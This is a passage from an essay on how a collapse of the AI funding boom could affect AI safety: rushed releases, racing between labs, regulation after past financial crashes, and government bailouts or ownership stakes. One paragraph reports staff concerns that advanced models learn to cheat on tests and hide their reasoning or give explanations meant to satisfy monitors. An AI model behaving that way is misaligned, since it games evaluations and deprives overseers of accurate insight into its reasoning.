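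Employees would also find it harder to object. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of February, one of them citing ethical concerns. Fewer people would risk resigning in protest during a slump, because they couldn't find another job as quickly as they can in a boom.

### Releasing models too soon

A company short of cash would be tempted to release models before it finished testing them. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that customers mostly pay according to use while many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default. Anthropic's five largest compute deals will eventually cost about $8.6 billion a month, and it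 would owe most of that even while it held back a finished model for testing. A company with $10 billion might not survive a month's delay that one with $131 billion could afford.

Economists call a related danger "gambling for resurrection". Shareholders of a nearly bankrupt company have little left to lose. A risky release might save their investment, and if it goes wrong, creditors and the public suffer most of the harm.

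Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies doubted whether the strongest of these could be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their two main concerns are that reinforcement learning can teach models to pass tests by cheating, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

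A collapse would not remove these models. The companies have already paid to train them, so releasing one would be among the quickest ways to raise revenue. A bankrupt company's creditors might have even fewer scruples about releasing them. Anthropic's founders largely control the company through a special share, according to thezvi, but a bankruptcy could shift that control to a court, the creditors or a buyer.

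OpenAI and Anthropic have both sometimes accepted delays. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and then planned to limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic postponed a training run to improve security and says it may hold models back even if doing so hurts the company, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. But neither company was short of money. Nobody has seen how either would behave close to bankruptcy, so the prediction that they would release unsafe models is plausible conjecture.

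### Less money, less racing

A collapse could also ease the commercial and competitive pressure that already weakens safeguards. Samuel Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, blamed commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors for companies' decision to keep building, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without first setting out detailed warning signs for the next level of risk, although it had promised in 2023 to do so, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that it had since revised that policy. Anthropic had no shortage of investors when it released the model. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

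Some theory supports the hope that a collapse would reduce racing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, extra teams and greater hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster, especially when skimping on precautions affects the race more than skill does. A collapse that left two companies instead of six should therefore make the race safer. It would also give more weight to a company's refusal of a customer's terms. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. With fewer companies left, the Pentagon might have had no alternative supplier.

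No team in that model runs out of money, however. In a real collapse, the need for income would probably matter most at the start, when several struggling companies were competing for the remaining customers. Racing would ease later if most of them had failed and the survivors had other sources of income, as Google does. This order of events is also conjecture. If it is right, companies would be most tempted to cut tests in the same early period when attackers gain most from cheap chips.

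### Whether weak companies are easier to regulate

Remmelt wants to use a crash to restrict AI companies because their executives would be too short of money and too distracted to fight new rules, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Remmelt prefers this to waiting for an AI accident because by the time an accident was bad enough to convince people, AI might be very hard to stop, and the industry might still raise money for supposedly safer models.

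*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts instead that people would ridicule talk of dangerous AI as a trick to raise share prices, many funders and journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would avoid the field. Todd likewise expected new laws to become harder to pass for some years. But everyone would have more time to prepare.

The two essays disagree less than it seems. Remmelt also expects warnings about powerful AI to persuade few people after a crash, and therefore wants a coalition of artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families harmed by deepfakes. The other essay also recommends working with people who study AI's present harms. The rules such a coalition wanted might reduce danger only by accident. Limits on data centres would slow the development of the most advanced AI, and making developers liable for damage would give them a reason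 to test their systems, but a ban on copying artists' work would do little to prevent a cyberattack.

If the boom collapsed because models had stopped improving, people who had warned about them would look foolish. In a credit collapse, companies could go bankrupt while their models kept improving, which would leave the companies weak and the warnings credible. Remmelt's plan would work best under those conditions, which are closer to what the evidence suggested in early December 2026.

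A crash would also hurt the political groups on both sides of AI regulation, but the opponents of regulation have more funding to lose. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules, according to Transformer. Technology investors and executives have put more than $100 million into a rival group, Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws.

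Earlier crashes did lead to major laws in the United States:

| Collapse | Main laws | Time from crash to law | What they regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Securities Act and Glass–Steagall Act (1933), Securities Exchange Act (1934) | 3½ to nearly 5 years | Share sales, banks and stock exchanges |
| 2000–2002 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act (2002) | A little over 2 years | Company accounts and auditors |
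| 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act (2010) | Nearly 2 years | Banks, derivatives and consumer loans |

After the dotcom crash, Congress regulated the behaviour that had cost people money, but it did not use the crash to regulate the internet. In March 2002 the Federal Communications Commission exempted broadband over cable from the stricter rules for telephone companies, partly to encourage investment. Product safety laws have more often followed deaths. In 1938, for example, Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe, after one killed more than 100 people. This history supports the prediction that an AI crash would bring new financial rules, such as limits on the debt behind data centres. It gives much less support to the hope that a crash would bring rules on dangerous capabilities.

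The laws would also come late, since even two years is longer than the attackers' early advantage would probably last. The laws of 1933–34 and 2010 passed only after voters elected a president from the other party. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, has said he will not allow "robust regulation" of AI. Sarbanes–Oxley is a more hopeful precedent. After huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, it passed the Senate 99–0, and a Republican president signed it.

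Demand for safety rules now comes mostly from fear of what AI can do. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar called on Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz said waiting until next year was indefensible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A crash might shift these politicians' attention to unemployment and lost savings.

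### A government with a stake in AI

If large AI companies were about to fail, a government might rescue them. The American debate began in late 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government support and quickly withdrew the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should not bail out AI companies. Yet OpenAI had asked the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand the industry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

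In 2026 the debate turned to public ownership. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth nearly $43 billion, and Altman wants its American competitors to do the same, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to use a one-time tax to take half the shares of the largest AI companies, along with voting rights and board seats. President Trump has suggested a government stake in Nvidia.

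Politicians and writers on the left and right oppose a bailout. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that House progressives drafted a resolution in October against giving extra money or special regulatory help to companies that fail because of AI. The conservative writer Horowitz argues in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that national security must not become an excuse to rescue every company that borrowed too much. This opposition may not last through a panic. In September 2008, the House rejected a bank rescue and share prices plunged. Four days after rejecting it, the House approved a revised version.

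A government can also help companies without paying them. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe "covert" bailouts, in which a government props up companies by loosening rules, cutting taxes or shielding them from competition. They apply the term to a bill that would make data centres easier to build, which seems a stretch, since easier building would do little for a company with too few customers. Their other example, from November, is more worrying. As investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Limiting liability costs taxpayers nothing at first, so a government could easily do more of it in a collapse, and developers would then have less reason to test their models.

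An open rescue would at least give the government control. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it replaced the chief executive. That May, GM and Chrysler accepted stricter fuel-economy standards, but so did eight carmakers that had not been rescued. A government that rescued an AI company could insist on independent tests before each release. It could also insist on unrestricted military use, as the Pentagon already has.

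Ownership would also give the government a reason to protect profits. A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth about $125 for each American, so a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each of them about $12.50. With Sanders's 50%, the loss would be ten times as large, but the government could use its votes to impose the rule directly. GM's case shows how hard it is to tell whether such a conflict of interest matters. In 2010, while the government was GM's largest shareholder, the road-safety regulator decided not to formally investigate faulty ignition switches later linked to 124 deaths. But it had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares.

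A government could prepare by deciding now what it would demand in return for a rescue. It could require outside tests before any release and forbid creditors to sell or publish a failed company's models without permission. It could also have someone other than the officials who write the safety rules manage any shares it takes in a rescued company. After Britain rescued its banks in 2008, it created a separate company to manage its shares in them at arm's length from ministers.
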